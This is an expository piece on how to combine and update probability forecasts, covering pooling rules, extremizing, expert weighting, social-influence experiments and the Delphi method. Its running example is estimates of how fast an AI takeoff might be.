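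The log-odds pool gives the same result whether people revise their estimates before or after pooling them, but the linear pool does not. Suppose all five people read a new experimental result and agree that it is four times as likely if takeoff will be fast as if it will not. With the log-odds pool, they get 67% in either order. With the linear pool, they get 62% if they revise first and 73% if they pool first. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) counts this among the faults of linear averaging. Another is that when someone averages with one person at a time, the result depends on the order in which she meets them.

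The linear pool gives the same probability for a range of outcomes whether the range is pooled as a whole or in parts. Suppose one forecaster gives 50% to a takeoff of under a year, 10% to one to three years and 40% to anything longer, while another gives 10%, 50% and 40%. Both therefore give 60% to a takeoff of under three years, and so does the linear pool. The log-odds pool extends to three categories by multiplying the two probabilities for each category, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to total 100%. This gives only 53% to a takeoff of under three years, which is a real disadvantage because the dividing lines in questions about takeoff are mostly arbitrary.

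### Treating an estimate as evidence

Any average lies between the lowest and highest estimates, but sometimes the right estimate is clearly outside that range. In an example of Christensen's that Easwaran and colleagues discuss, a doctor is 97% confident that she has calculated the right dose. An equally qualified colleague does the calculation independently and is 96% confident of the same dose. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident, but she should be more confident because her colleague independently reached the same answer.

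The Bayesian alternative is to treat the colleague's estimate as a piece of evidence, like a test result:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that an expert would give this estimate if the claim is true, divided by the probability that the expert would give it if the claim is false. For example, someone who initially assigns a 10% probability to a fast takeoff starts with odds of 1:9.

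1. She hears a report that is three times as likely if takeoff is going to be fast. Her odds become 3:9, or 25%.
2. She hears a second report of equal force from someone who worked independently. Her odds become 9:9, or 50%.
3. If the second person had instead copied the first, he would have said the same thing in either case. The likelihood ratio of his report is 1, and she stays at 25%.

When another person's estimate is treated as evidence, its size matters less than it does in an average. Someone who would give a 90% chance of fast takeoff whether or not it was going to happen provides no evidence by saying so. But an estimate of 30% from someone who has dismissed fast takeoff for years could be strong evidence for it, since something must have changed his mind.

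The method is correct in principle but very hard to follow. The forecaster must consider in advance every estimate each person might give, and how likely that estimate would be if the claim were true or false. Easwaran et al. count more than 300,000 combinations for two related claims and two colleagues who answer in multiples of 10%. Because no takeoff has happened yet, she also can't look up how often people who said 90% were right.

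Easwaran and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut, which is to multiply everyone's odds together. For two people with probabilities p and q, this gives

P = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

If both people say 70%, multiplying their odds of 7:3 gives 49:9, or about 84%. For Christensen's two doctors, the result is above 99.8%. This rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule if people's estimates are independent given the truth and the chance of someone reporting q is proportional to q when the claim is true and to 1 − q when it is false (other reporting patterns also work). The order of the estimates doesn't affect the result.

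However, the multiplicative rule gives only 3.3% when applied to the five takeoff estimates. The forecaster barely moves from 2%, even though the other four people average 50%. This is because the rule treats 50% as neutral, so the two estimates of 30% count as evidence against a fast takeoff, the estimate of 50% has no effect, and only the estimate of 90% raises hers. Yet someone who expected most people to say 5% would consider 30% high.

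The neutral point should be whatever people would have said before doing their own research. Easwaran and colleagues imagine friends in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time, planning a day at the beach. If three of them each say 80%, they have added nothing to what they all knew, so the combined estimate should stay at 80%. The plain rule would give over 98%. To correct this, the rule should count only how far each person's odds have moved from the shared starting point. A century of weather records makes that starting point easy to find, but takeoff forecasters have not agreed on one.

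The plain rule can also fail when people's evidence bears only indirectly on what they are estimating. Suppose an urn contains some fair coins and some biased coins that land heads two times in three. Two people draw one coin, and each, from separate evidence about the urn, gives it a 60% chance of landing heads. Multiplying their odds of heads, as the plain rule does, would give 69%, which is impossible because no coin in the urn has more than a 67% chance. They should instead multiply their odds that the coin is biased. Each thinks there is a 60% chance that it is, so together they get a 69% chance that it is biased, and the chance of heads is 0.69 × 2/3 + 0.31 × 1/2, or about 62%.

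Suppose two forecasters both give a fast takeoff a 70% probability. If they have read the same papers and each concluded that the papers support 70%, their agreement is a reason to trust that figure, but only a weak reason to go above it. If one has studied chip production and the other has seen unpublished results at an AI company, it is more reasonable to multiply their odds, which gives about 84%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that when the opinions concern an objective chance, multiplying in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. Forecasters who rely on the same papers should therefore not multiply, because they would count the same evidence twice.

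### How many opinions there are

In most groups, people's estimates are only partly independent of one another. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

The calculation is short. Suppose n people make errors of the same typical size, with variance v, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of c. The variance of the error in their average is then v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. For m people with independent errors it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

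m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Five people whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent people. Adding more people hardly helps. Even a hundred count as less than 1.7, because m can never exceed 1/c, where c is the correlation. If the correlation is 0.3, five people count as 2.3, and no crowd counts as more than 3.4.

A correlation of 0.6 is not unusually high. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated yearly advertising sales from the same five pieces of information. Their estimates correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies cited in the paper found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures can't go straight into the formula, because experts' estimates can correlate without their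 errors doing so: two experts who are both right will also agree. But the causes the paper discusses, such as shared data and similar training, can also produce shared errors, even when the experts don't copy each other.

Takeoff forecasters extrapolate the same METR measurements, argue about the same few estimates of how quickly research gets harder, and in some cases run the same model. If one of those inputs is wrong, the error carries into every forecast that uses it. Nobody can measure how strongly the forecasters' errors correlate without outcomes to compare the forecasts with, so any value used for that correlation is a guess.

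The forecaster can use the formula to decide whose estimate to look for next. Suppose her expected squared error is 1. Averaging her estimate with that of an equally accurate colleague whose errors correlate with hers at 0.9 would reduce it to 0.95. Averaging with someone from another field, whose expected squared error is 2 but whose errors are uncorrelated with hers, would reduce it to 0.75. The less accurate person helps more because his errors are less correlated with hers. Broomell and Budescu cite a similar result by Robin Hogarth, who found that adding people who lower a group's average correlation can be worth more than adding the most accurate individuals.

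### Making the average more extreme

In forecasting tournaments, researchers have often found that the average of many people's probabilities is too close to 50%. They correct for this by "extremizing", which means pushing the average towards 0 or 1. The usual formula turns an average p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which is the same as multiplying its log-odds by a. With a = 2.5, it changes 70% to 89% and 30% to 11%.

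Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why this might work. One reason is that random errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the best possible estimate is 99%, an estimate can be at most one point too high but dozens of points too low, so the mean falls below 99%. The median avoids this problem, and averaging log-odds arguably does too.

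The other reason affects every kind of average. A sensible forecaster knows she is missing information that other people have, so she moves her estimate towards 50%. If a hundred people each say 60% based on different facts, someone who knew all those facts might be justified in saying 90%. The average is then too cautious even though no individual made a mistake.

Baron and colleagues tested the formula on the first year of a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Nearly 2,000 people answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each of 80 questions with two possible answers, the researchers split the forecasters by their self-rated expertise on that question. They then looked for the value of *a* that gave the best Brier score overall.

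| Forecasters and type of average | Best value of a | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 17% |

The pattern fits their explanation. People who consider themselves experts think they are missing less information, so their average needs less correction, and the median needs less correction than the mean. The researchers measured the improvement on the same questions they had used to choose a, which slightly overstates it. Satopää (2014) describes a related method that extremizes the average log-odds and lists several other studies in which extremizing helped.

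Extremizing doesn't always help. Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best value of the extremizing parameter a was below 1, presumably because people's estimates were already much too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when an average should move towards the middle. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that a free parameter gives whoever pools the estimates more room to choose the answer. The results of past questions limit that freedom in a tournament, but there are no such results for takeoff, so a person who wants a lower number can raise a.

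A forecaster also has to know which way to push. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* says that, more precisely, an average should move away from a prior probability, which needn't be 50%. This is the same neutral point that caused trouble for the multiplicative rule, and one formula connects the two methods with the log-odds pool. If L₀ is the log-odds of the shared starting point, and k is the number of independent opinions that the group's estimates are worth, then

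L(P) = L₀ + k × (average log-odds − L₀)

When k is 1, this is the log-odds pool. When k is the number of people, it is the multiplicative rule with an adjusted starting point. Values in between extremize the average by a factor of k. It is rough to use Clemen and Winkler's effective number as k, because their calculation is about errors in numerical estimates, and Easwaran and colleagues say that nobody has found a simple general way to handle dependence in the multiplicative rule. Even so, the formula shows how much depends on the two things the forecaster doesn't know. For the five estimates it gives:

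| Shared starting point | Worth one opinion | Worth about 1.5 | Worth five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 51% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 34% | 35% | 50% |
| 50% | 34% | 27% | 3% |

Extremizing lowers the answer if the starting point is 50% and raises it if the starting point is 10%. In the tournament, 50% was a fair choice because many questions had two possible answers and the forecasters had no common reason to lean towards either. A takeoff of under a year is one of many possible durations, so there is no particular reason to treat 50% as neutral.

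The case for extremizing is also weaker for takeoff estimates. Extremizing corrects for the caution of people who each have only some of the facts, and people who have mostly read the same papers have fewer separate facts to combine. Some of them may already be too confident. At least one of the person who says 90% and the forecaster who says 2% surely is, since much the same evidence can't justify both estimates. Someone combining these estimates would do better to leave the average as it is than to apply a factor of 2.5 taken from questions about elections.

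### Pooling whole distributions

So far the forecaster has asked only whether takeoff will last less than a year. People planning for takeoff need probabilities for the full range of possible durations, and combining different people's forecasts of this kind requires another choice.

Suppose one person gives an 80% chance that takeoff will take between one and three years, with a median of two. Another gives an 80% chance that it will take between nine and fifteen years, with a median of twelve. Both split the remaining 20% evenly between shorter and longer durations.

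The forecaster could average their probabilities for each duration, which is the linear pool again. The result peaks around two years and again around twelve, and gives at most 10% to everything between three and nine years. Or she could average their quantiles, the durations at which their cumulative probabilities are equal. The medians of two and twelve years average to seven, the lower ends of the ranges to five, and the upper ends to nine. She would then be 80% confident that takeoff will last between five and nine years, an outcome both of them consider very unlikely.

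In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) compared the two methods using economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. They proved that both give the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. This can be an advantage because, as Taylor and Meng point out in later work on pooling, averaging probabilities tends to widen the combined distribution by adding the disagreement between people to each person's own uncertainty. If ten well-calibrated economists expect inflation of around 2% and their medians differ by a few tenths of a point, averaging their probabilities will give a distribution that is a little too wide, and averaging quantiles can correct that.

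The correction can also go too far. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, applied quantile averaging to expert judgements from 49 studies where the true values were known. In 28 of them, a statistical test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that the quantile average was accurate, and in 15 it did so at the 0.1% level. The averaged distributions were the most precise of those he compared, but less accurate.

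How to combine takeoff estimates depends on why people disagree. The economists have roughly the same picture of the economy and interpret it slightly differently. Many takeoff forecasters disagree about whether a feedback loop exists at all. If it does, takeoff could be over in months, and if it doesn't, progress has to wait for more chips and experiments. There is no reason to expect the truth to lie halfway between these outcomes. A government that prepared for a seven-year takeoff would be unprepared if it took two. Averaging probabilities at least accounts for both possibilities.

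Quantile averages also change with the units. If the forecaster averages durations of two and twelve years, she gets seven years. If she averages the corresponding speeds, one-half and one-twelfth of a takeoff per year, the result is equivalent to about three and a half years. Averaging probabilities gives the same result in either unit, which is useful when people disagree about whether they are forecasting a speed or a length of time.

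*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes a third method, which takes the median of people's cumulative probabilities at each duration. When experts are independent and well calibrated, the result is better calibrated and sharper than the average. But a median may not reflect a minority's view at all. If three people expect two years and two expect twelve, the pooled forecast matches the three. The median of the forecaster's original five estimates would still be 30% if the person who said 90% had said 31%.

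### Pooling the start date and the speed together

A plan for takeoff usually depends on both when takeoff starts and how long it lasts. An early start followed by a fast takeoff would leave the least time to prepare. Estimating the probability of that combination by pooling everyone's start dates and durations separately, then multiplying the resulting probabilities, can be very inaccurate.

Suppose one colleague thinks AGI is easy to build, and gives 80% to an automated coder before 2030 and 80% to a takeoff of under a year after that. Another thinks it is hard, and gives 20% to each. Both treat the two events as independent. Averaging their estimates gives 50% for each event, and multiplying those averages gives 25% for "early and fast". But the first colleague's own probability for the combination is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the second's is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, which average to 34%.

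The extra nine points come from a correlation that neither colleague believes in. Easwaran et al. give a similar example with two coins and treat the new correlation as another fault of linear averaging. The log-odds pool doesn't introduce this correlation and gives 25% for "early and fast".

Here, though, the correlation seems right. The forecaster doesn't know which colleague understands AI better, and the start date will be evidence of which one does. If the automated coder arrives in 2029, she should trust the first colleague more and expect a faster takeoff. The linear pool of the joint forecasts makes this update automatically, raising her probability of a takeoff of under a year from 50% to 68%. If she had pooled the two questions separately and multiplied the results, the early start would not have changed her forecast of takeoff speed.

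Many forecasters, including Davidson and Kokotajlo, think that the date of AI takeoff and its speed are related. Separate medians for the date and the speed don't show this relationship. Anyone who forecasts by simulation can preserve it by publishing the individual runs, each with its own start date and duration. Mixing equal numbers of runs from two people gives the equally weighted linear pool of their joint forecasts, without anyone having to specify a correlation.

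### Choosing weights without a track record

The choice of weights affects the combined estimate more than the choice of pooling formula. If the forecaster raises the weight on her own estimate of 2% from one-fifth to four-fifths, the linear pool falls from 40% to 12% and the log-odds pool from 34% to 4%. Switching between the pools never changes the result that much.

People normally weight experts' estimates by past accuracy. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) notes that weighted averaging, unlike simple averaging, needs data on past performance. When there is no such data, some researchers ask experts test questions from the same field and weight them by how well they do. Hanea (2018) describes a heated debate about whether this is worthwhile. Opponents of performance weights argue that stable differences between experts are too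 hard to measure. The problem is worse for takeoff, because the available test questions are about benchmarks and company revenue, and people who disagree completely about takeoff can give the same answers to those.

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports that how closely the experts on a panel agree does not predict how well the panel performs, which is evidence against giving less weight to whoever is far from the rest. It also reports that some of the experts' percentage errors are enormous, which makes it harder for a larger panel to average the errors away. A forecaster who dropped the 2% and the 90% as outliers would be left with three similar estimates, but she would have no reason to think them more accurate.

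In the IARPA tournament, Baron and colleagues got better average scores when they weighted people by their self-rated expertise on each question and gave no weight to the lowest ratings. People could tell when they knew little about those questions, for example when one concerned the politics of a country they had never read about. But on takeoff, people who call themselves experts may mainly mean that they have thought about it a lot.

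This leaves equal weights as the natural starting point. *Combining forecasts*, a 1989 review of a large literature, found that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. However, each separate line of reasoning should get equal weight, rather than each person. If the two people who said 30% took that number from the same model, their estimates should count as one, which moves the linear pool from 40% to 43% and the log-odds pool from 34% to 35%.

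A forecaster who still wants to give her own view more weight can check what her weights imply. If she puts half the weight on herself and an eighth on each of the four others, she counts her opinion four times as much as any one of theirs. In a log-odds pool where all five make independent errors, those weights are best only if her typical error is half the size of each of the others'. If she uses the linear pool because she thinks exactly one of the five has the right probability, she is giving herself a 50% chance of being that one. She can ask whether she would have made either claim before she heard that the others disagreed.

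## How discussion moves individual estimates

The pooling formulas treat each person's estimate as fixed. In practice, forecasters read each other's posts, argue, and revise their estimates before anyone collects them.

Suppose Ana gives a 10% chance to a takeoff of under a year and Ben gives 60%. After they talk, or after a larger group does, estimates can move in four ways:

- People converge on the middle of the group. Ana goes up to 25% and Ben comes down to 45%.
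- The group shifts to a more extreme position than its starting average. Four people who begin at 60%, 65%, 75% and 80%, an average of 70%, all end up near 85%. Psychologists call this group polarization.
- People move too little because they give their own opinion too much weight. Ana goes to 12%, although she has no reason to think herself a better judge than Ben.
- People return to their old estimate after the conversation. Ana says 30% at the end of a workshop and 10% again a month later.

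Estimates can converge and polarize at the same time, as they did for the four people who ended up near 85%. The direction in which an estimate moves also doesn't show whether anyone learned something, which has to be tested separately.

### Two models of repeated influence

The statistician Morris DeGroot described the simplest model in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). Each person replaces her estimate with a weighted average of everybody's current estimates, including her own, and does the same again once the others have revised theirs. If Ana and Ben each put 70% of the weight on themselves and 30% on the other, the first round gives

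Ana: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%

Ben: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

In the second round, the estimates move from 25% and 45% to 31% and 39%. The gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 20, then 8, then about 3, and both estimates converge on 35%, although neither person has learned anything new about AI. They would still converge on 35% if each person gave the other's estimate only 5% of the weight, but it would take more rounds.

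Unequal weights change the estimate they converge on. If Ana gives Ben's estimate only 10% weight while he still gives hers 30%, they agree on 22.5%, much closer to her original estimate. She has three times his influence because she is more stubborn, whether or not she knows more. In a larger group, a person's influence also depends on how many people listen to them and how many people listen to those listeners.

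DeGroot's model makes everyone agree eventually, as long as influence can pass between all of them. Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed after three years. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen allowed for lasting disagreement in *Social Influence and Opinions* (1990) by having each person keep giving some weight to their starting position. Suppose half of each new estimate comes from the person's original number and half from the DeGroot average. Ana's first revision is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 25%, or 17.5%.

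| Round | Ana and Ben in DeGroot's model | Ana and Ben in Friedkin and Johnsen's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% and 60% | 10% and 60% |
| 1 | 25% and 45% | 17.5% and 52.5% |
| 2 | 31% and 39% | 19% and 51% |
| 3 | 33.4% and 36.6% | 19.3% and 50.7% |
| End | 35% and 35% | 19.4% and 50.6% |

Ana may be attached to her original number without being stubborn. She based it on arguments she accepted before she heard Ben's, and she still has those arguments to consider whenever she reconsiders her estimate.

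Friedkin and Johnsen's model can also produce the fourth movement. Suppose the conversation ends with Ana at 19.4%, and she shifts the weight she was giving Ben back to her own current estimate. The next time she reconsiders, her estimate becomes 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 19.4%, or 14.7%. The time after that it falls to 12.3%, and it gradually returns to 10%. In DeGroot's model, her estimate would stay where it was when they stopped talking.

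People may also return to their earlier estimates because they never changed their minds. In experiments that Solomon Asch published in 1951, some participants gave an obviously false answer after hearing everyone else give it. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated the experiment in 1955 and found that people conformed less when they answered anonymously, so part of the original effect came from a wish to fit in. A forecaster who says 30% in a room full of people saying 50% may likewise be giving a higher number than they believe in order to fit in.

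The main experiments on how discussion moves estimates collected their final answers within minutes of the exchange, so they can't show how much of the movement lasts.

### How much weight people give to advice

The 30% weight that Ana and Ben give each other's estimates is realistic, because advice typically gets about that much in experiments where people can revise an estimate after seeing someone else's. For *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them advisers' estimates and let them revise. People trusted good advisers more than poor ones but gave both less weight than their own opinion. Advisers also lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

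One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not the reasons for anyone else's. Christensen wouldn't accept this as a reason to favour one's own answer.

In *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009), Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed that the average weight people put on advice is misleading, because on a given question many people ignore the advice completely while others move about halfway toward it. Suppose two people are equally accurate, each with an expected squared error of 1, and their errors are independent. Someone who moves halfway to the other's estimate cuts her expected squared error to 0.5, and someone who moves 30% of the way cuts it to 0.58, which is nearly as good. But if 40% of people don't move and 60% go halfway, the average weight on advice is still 30%, yet the average expected squared error is 0.7, because the people who don't move still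 have an error of 1.

The calculation assumes that the adviser is as accurate as the person advised, which an experimenter can check when the estimates are of historical dates. When a forecaster of takeoff speed moves from 10% to 12% after hearing someone else's estimate of 60%, observers can't tell whether she is overrating herself or has correctly judged that the other estimate carries little information.

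### Groups that become more extreme

In the classic experiment on polarization, Moscovici and Zavalloni (*The group as a polarizer of attitudes*, 1969) had small groups of French secondary-school students discuss President de Gaulle and, separately, Americans. The students began with a mildly favourable view of de Gaulle and a mildly unfavourable view of Americans, and both views became more extreme after discussion. In later experiments on racial prejudice, prejudiced students likewise became more prejudiced after talking to each other.

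A group's average estimate can become more extreme even if no one goes beyond the majority's original view. If three forecasters say 80% and one says 40%, the average is 70%. If the fourth then moves to 80%, the average rises to 80% because the group has converged on the majority view. If the individuals had polarized, the first three would have moved above 80%. Researchers have found cases of both.

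Discussion can make people more confident in a view they already held, and this is easiest to explain by the arguments they hear. In a group that leans towards expecting a fast takeoff, most of the arguments will be for a fast takeoff, and some will be new to some members. A member who already expected one hears several more reasons to expect it and few against. She may be right to become more confident if the arguments are good and fairly selected. If people joined the group because they expected a fast takeoff, the selection isn't fair, and she would have heard different arguments elsewhere.

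De Gaulle's merits have no correct value on a scale, so Moscovici and Zavalloni couldn't ask whether the students' attitudes had become more accurate.

### Exchanging numbers without reasons

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known warning against letting people see each other's estimates. Lorenz and colleagues put 144 students into twelve groups of twelve in a Swiss laboratory. Each student, alone at a computer, answered each of six factual questions five times, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities recorded in 2006. Between attempts, the students saw their group's average for two of the questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing for the remaining two. They earned money for accuracy in every round, so they had no financial reason to agree with each other.

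Seeing other people's answers made the students' estimates much more similar but didn't make the group's combined answer significantly more accurate. As the estimates shifted, the true value tended to end up closer to the edge of the group's range than before, so the narrow range would have misled anyone who consulted the group afterwards. The students also became more confident than those who hadn't seen others' answers.

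The combined answer was the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates so that a few enormous guesses don't dominate. The actual number of murders was 198, while the first guesses had an ordinary average of 838 and a geometric mean of 174.

Lorenz and colleagues' result is less discouraging for individuals than for anyone pooling their answers. A simple identity connects the two:

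average individual squared error = squared error of the group's average + variance of the estimates

If two students guess 100 and 340 murders and then move to 200 and 240, their average stays at 220, so the pair is no more accurate. But the typical individual goes from being more than 100 away from the truth to being within about 30. The same must have happened in the experiment, because variance fell and the group's error didn't rise, and a reanalysis by the psychologist Simon Farrell confirmed it. An exchange can therefore improve a forecaster's own estimate while making her group's agreement less informative to everyone else.

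Six years later, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found in a larger experiment, reported in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, that the group's average could improve too. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. Each answered three times. Some worked alone, while the others belonged to networks of 40 and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in the rest one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else.

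In the 13 decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, the average individual error by 23%, and the error of the group's average by 10%. When people worked alone and revised twice, individual error fell by only 3% and the group's average didn't improve.

The group's average improved because people who were more accurate to begin with tended to revise less, and in DeGroot's model people who revise less have more influence. The 13 centralised networks showed no reliable gain. Their average moved towards the central person's estimate, which helped when that estimate was on the same side of the average as the truth and hurt otherwise.

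Becker's team thought the Swiss experiment had been too small to detect an improvement in the average. But Becker also ran an experiment on financial forecasts in which the groups converged on their starting average, so individuals became more accurate without the average improving.

### Letting people argue

None of those participants could explain their answers. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people could. A speaker on stage asked 5,180 people at a live event eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to write down each answer. The audience then formed groups of five, and each group had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

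The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. Individuals' error also fell, by 31% on average. On questions the groups hadn't discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced error by less than 3%, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain.

The agreed answer of a single group was no more accurate than the average of five separate first answers. Discussion improved accuracy only when answers from several groups were combined. It made answers within each group more alike but pushed the groups' averages further apart, which Navajas and colleagues compare to polarization. The average of five revised answers from people in different groups was more accurate than the average first answer of the entire auditorium.

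Estimates can improve even as groups polarize, provided that someone combines the estimates of groups that have talked separately. Someone who wants opinions on takeoff would do better to consult one person from each of five separate circles than five people from the same one, though it is hard to find five circles that don't all read the same few authors.

How the groups used their minute is harder to establish. Navajas and colleagues tested seven simple rules, including taking the median and following the most confident person, but none predicted answers as accurate as the groups' actual answers. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together, though people's memory of how a group reached an answer isn't very strong evidence.

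*Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2025) reports a replication that recorded the conversations. In it, 500 people discussed similar questions by text chat in groups of four. The groups' agreed answers had about 40% less error than the averages of their members' first answers. Raters then read the chats and scored how far each group had combined its members' numbers and how far it had worked out a new answer from parts. For example, a group estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower could average its members' guesses, or could reason that the tower is about as tall as a building with 100 storeys of 3.5 metres each, which gives 350 metres.

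Groups that worked from parts had less error, but the correlation was weak, at −0.20. The second study was a better test of cause because Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told half of 60 new groups to break the problem into parts and the other half to combine their numbers. The groups that broke the problem into parts did better. According to a third study, with 160 people, the advantage came from using this method together, and individuals who used it alone didn't benefit.

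Forecasters can break takeoff speed into parts, much as people can estimate a building's height by counting its storeys. They can ask how much faster AI makes research, how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much computing power experiments need. But while most people know roughly how high a storey is, nobody has comparable knowledge of how fast an AI's research taste will improve. A group may therefore multiply several shared mistakes and arrive at an answer that feels carefully reasoned.

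### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict between the experiments disappears when individual accuracy is separated from the accuracy of the group's average. Individuals usually became more accurate, including in Lorenz's groups. The results conflict mainly on whether the group's average did too.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. That fits his 2017 experiment with Becker, but centralisation can't be the whole explanation, because even a single dominant person sometimes improves the group's estimate. Suppose five people estimate that takeoff will last 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 years, and it actually lasts three. Their average is 20 years. If one of them, chosen at random, pulls the others towards his estimate, the average has a four-in-five chance of moving down towards the truth.

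*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four earlier experiments with 2,885 people, including those of Lorenz and Becker. When a few first guesses were enormously too high, concentrated influence tended to reduce the group's error. When the guesses were spread more evenly, groups did better if everyone had similar influence. The paper concludes that no single structure of influence is best for all questions. Estimates of how long takeoff will last can easily include a few enormous guesses, whereas a probability can't exceed 100%, so the same group might need different rules for the two kinds of estimate.

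*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) is the most direct comparison of talking with exchanging numbers. It covers the earlier data and a new experiment on 4,000 people in 200 groups of 20. Each group answered one of ten questions. Half of the groups chatted for three minutes, and in the other half, members saw each other's numerical estimates over several rounds.

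Neither method was reliably better. Exchanging numbers improved the group's average in 61% of cases in the earlier data but only 45% in the new experiment, which is consistent with no effect. Chatting improved it in 55% and 54%. The results of chatting became much clearer once the researchers divided the groups by where most members had started:

| Starting position of most members | Chat improved the average, earlier data | Chat improved the average, new experiment |
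|---|---|---|
| Same side of the group's average as the truth | 66% | 69% |
| Opposite side from the truth | 36% | 40% |

Their explanation is that an open conversation gives some people much more influence than others. The group's estimate moves towards theirs, and if most members' estimates are on the same side of the average as the truth, a dominant speaker's probably is too. Groups were more likely to improve when the person who sent the most messages started on that side. Talkative people were hardly any more accurate than quiet ones. The researchers also tested whether the starting positions mattered more in groups where a few people did most of the talking, but the result was too uncertain to tell.

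Takeoff forecasters can't use this as a rule for deciding whether to hold a discussion, because they would first have to know roughly where the best estimate lies. The five forecasts of 2%, 30%, 30%, 50% and 90% average about 40%, with three below the average and two above. Discussion is more likely to help than to hurt if the best estimate on the available evidence is below 40%, and more likely to hurt if it is above 40%.

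### What checkable answers make possible

Most of these tasks had checkable answers, such as the height of a tower or the number of sweets in a jar, so the researchers could tell that a group had improved. If takeoff forecasters start at 10% and 60% and finish at 30% and 40%, an observer can measure how far they converged but not whether they became more accurate.

The groups' improvement may also have depended on the questions having checkable answers. Becker's decentralised networks did better because accurate people revised their estimates less, presumably since they had some sense of how well they knew the subject. People get that sense by estimating prices, distances and crowds all their lives and sometimes finding out that they were wrong, but takeoff forecasters have never been able to check their estimates against a real takeoff. The most stubborn forecaster might be the best informed,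 or might just have published the strongest opinion. Even on ordinary questions, stubbornness isn't a dependable sign of accuracy. In the experiment on 4,000 people, groups became less accurate when the inaccurate people were the stubborn ones.

A shared bias is also harder to notice in takeoff forecasts than in experiments, where the experimenter eventually reveals the true number. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that when a crowd starts out biased, social influence gathers people more tightly around the wrong value, which looks like agreement. Lorenz and colleagues presume that herding is even stronger for opinions with no predefined correct answer, but they didn't test this, and the experiments on de Gaulle and on murder statistics differ in too many ways to compare directly.

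The participants were also mostly strangers who spent a few minutes on each question. Takeoff forecasters know each other's reputations, sometimes work for each other, and may have argued about the subject for ten years. They can learn more from each other than strangers guessing calories can, but they also have more reason to give in to a famous colleague or to avoid backing down in public. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát expect status and group norms to make influence even more unequal in real organisations than in their chat rooms.

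### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of discussion without the pressure of a meeting. In a typical version:

1. Each expert answers the question alone and gives reasons.
2. A coordinator sends everybody an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons.
3. The experts revise. Those who remain far from the middle explain why.
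4. The coordinator repeats this until the answers stop changing much, then reports their median or average.

Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague and to change one's mind without embarrassment. The written format also stops a talkative person from taking up most of the time. Neither prevents convergence, and the summary may even encourage it by showing everyone where the middle is.

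The older evidence on Delphi is mostly favourable. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed it in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Delphi groups were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with two ties. These counts don't reflect the size of the differences, and the studies used different versions of the method.

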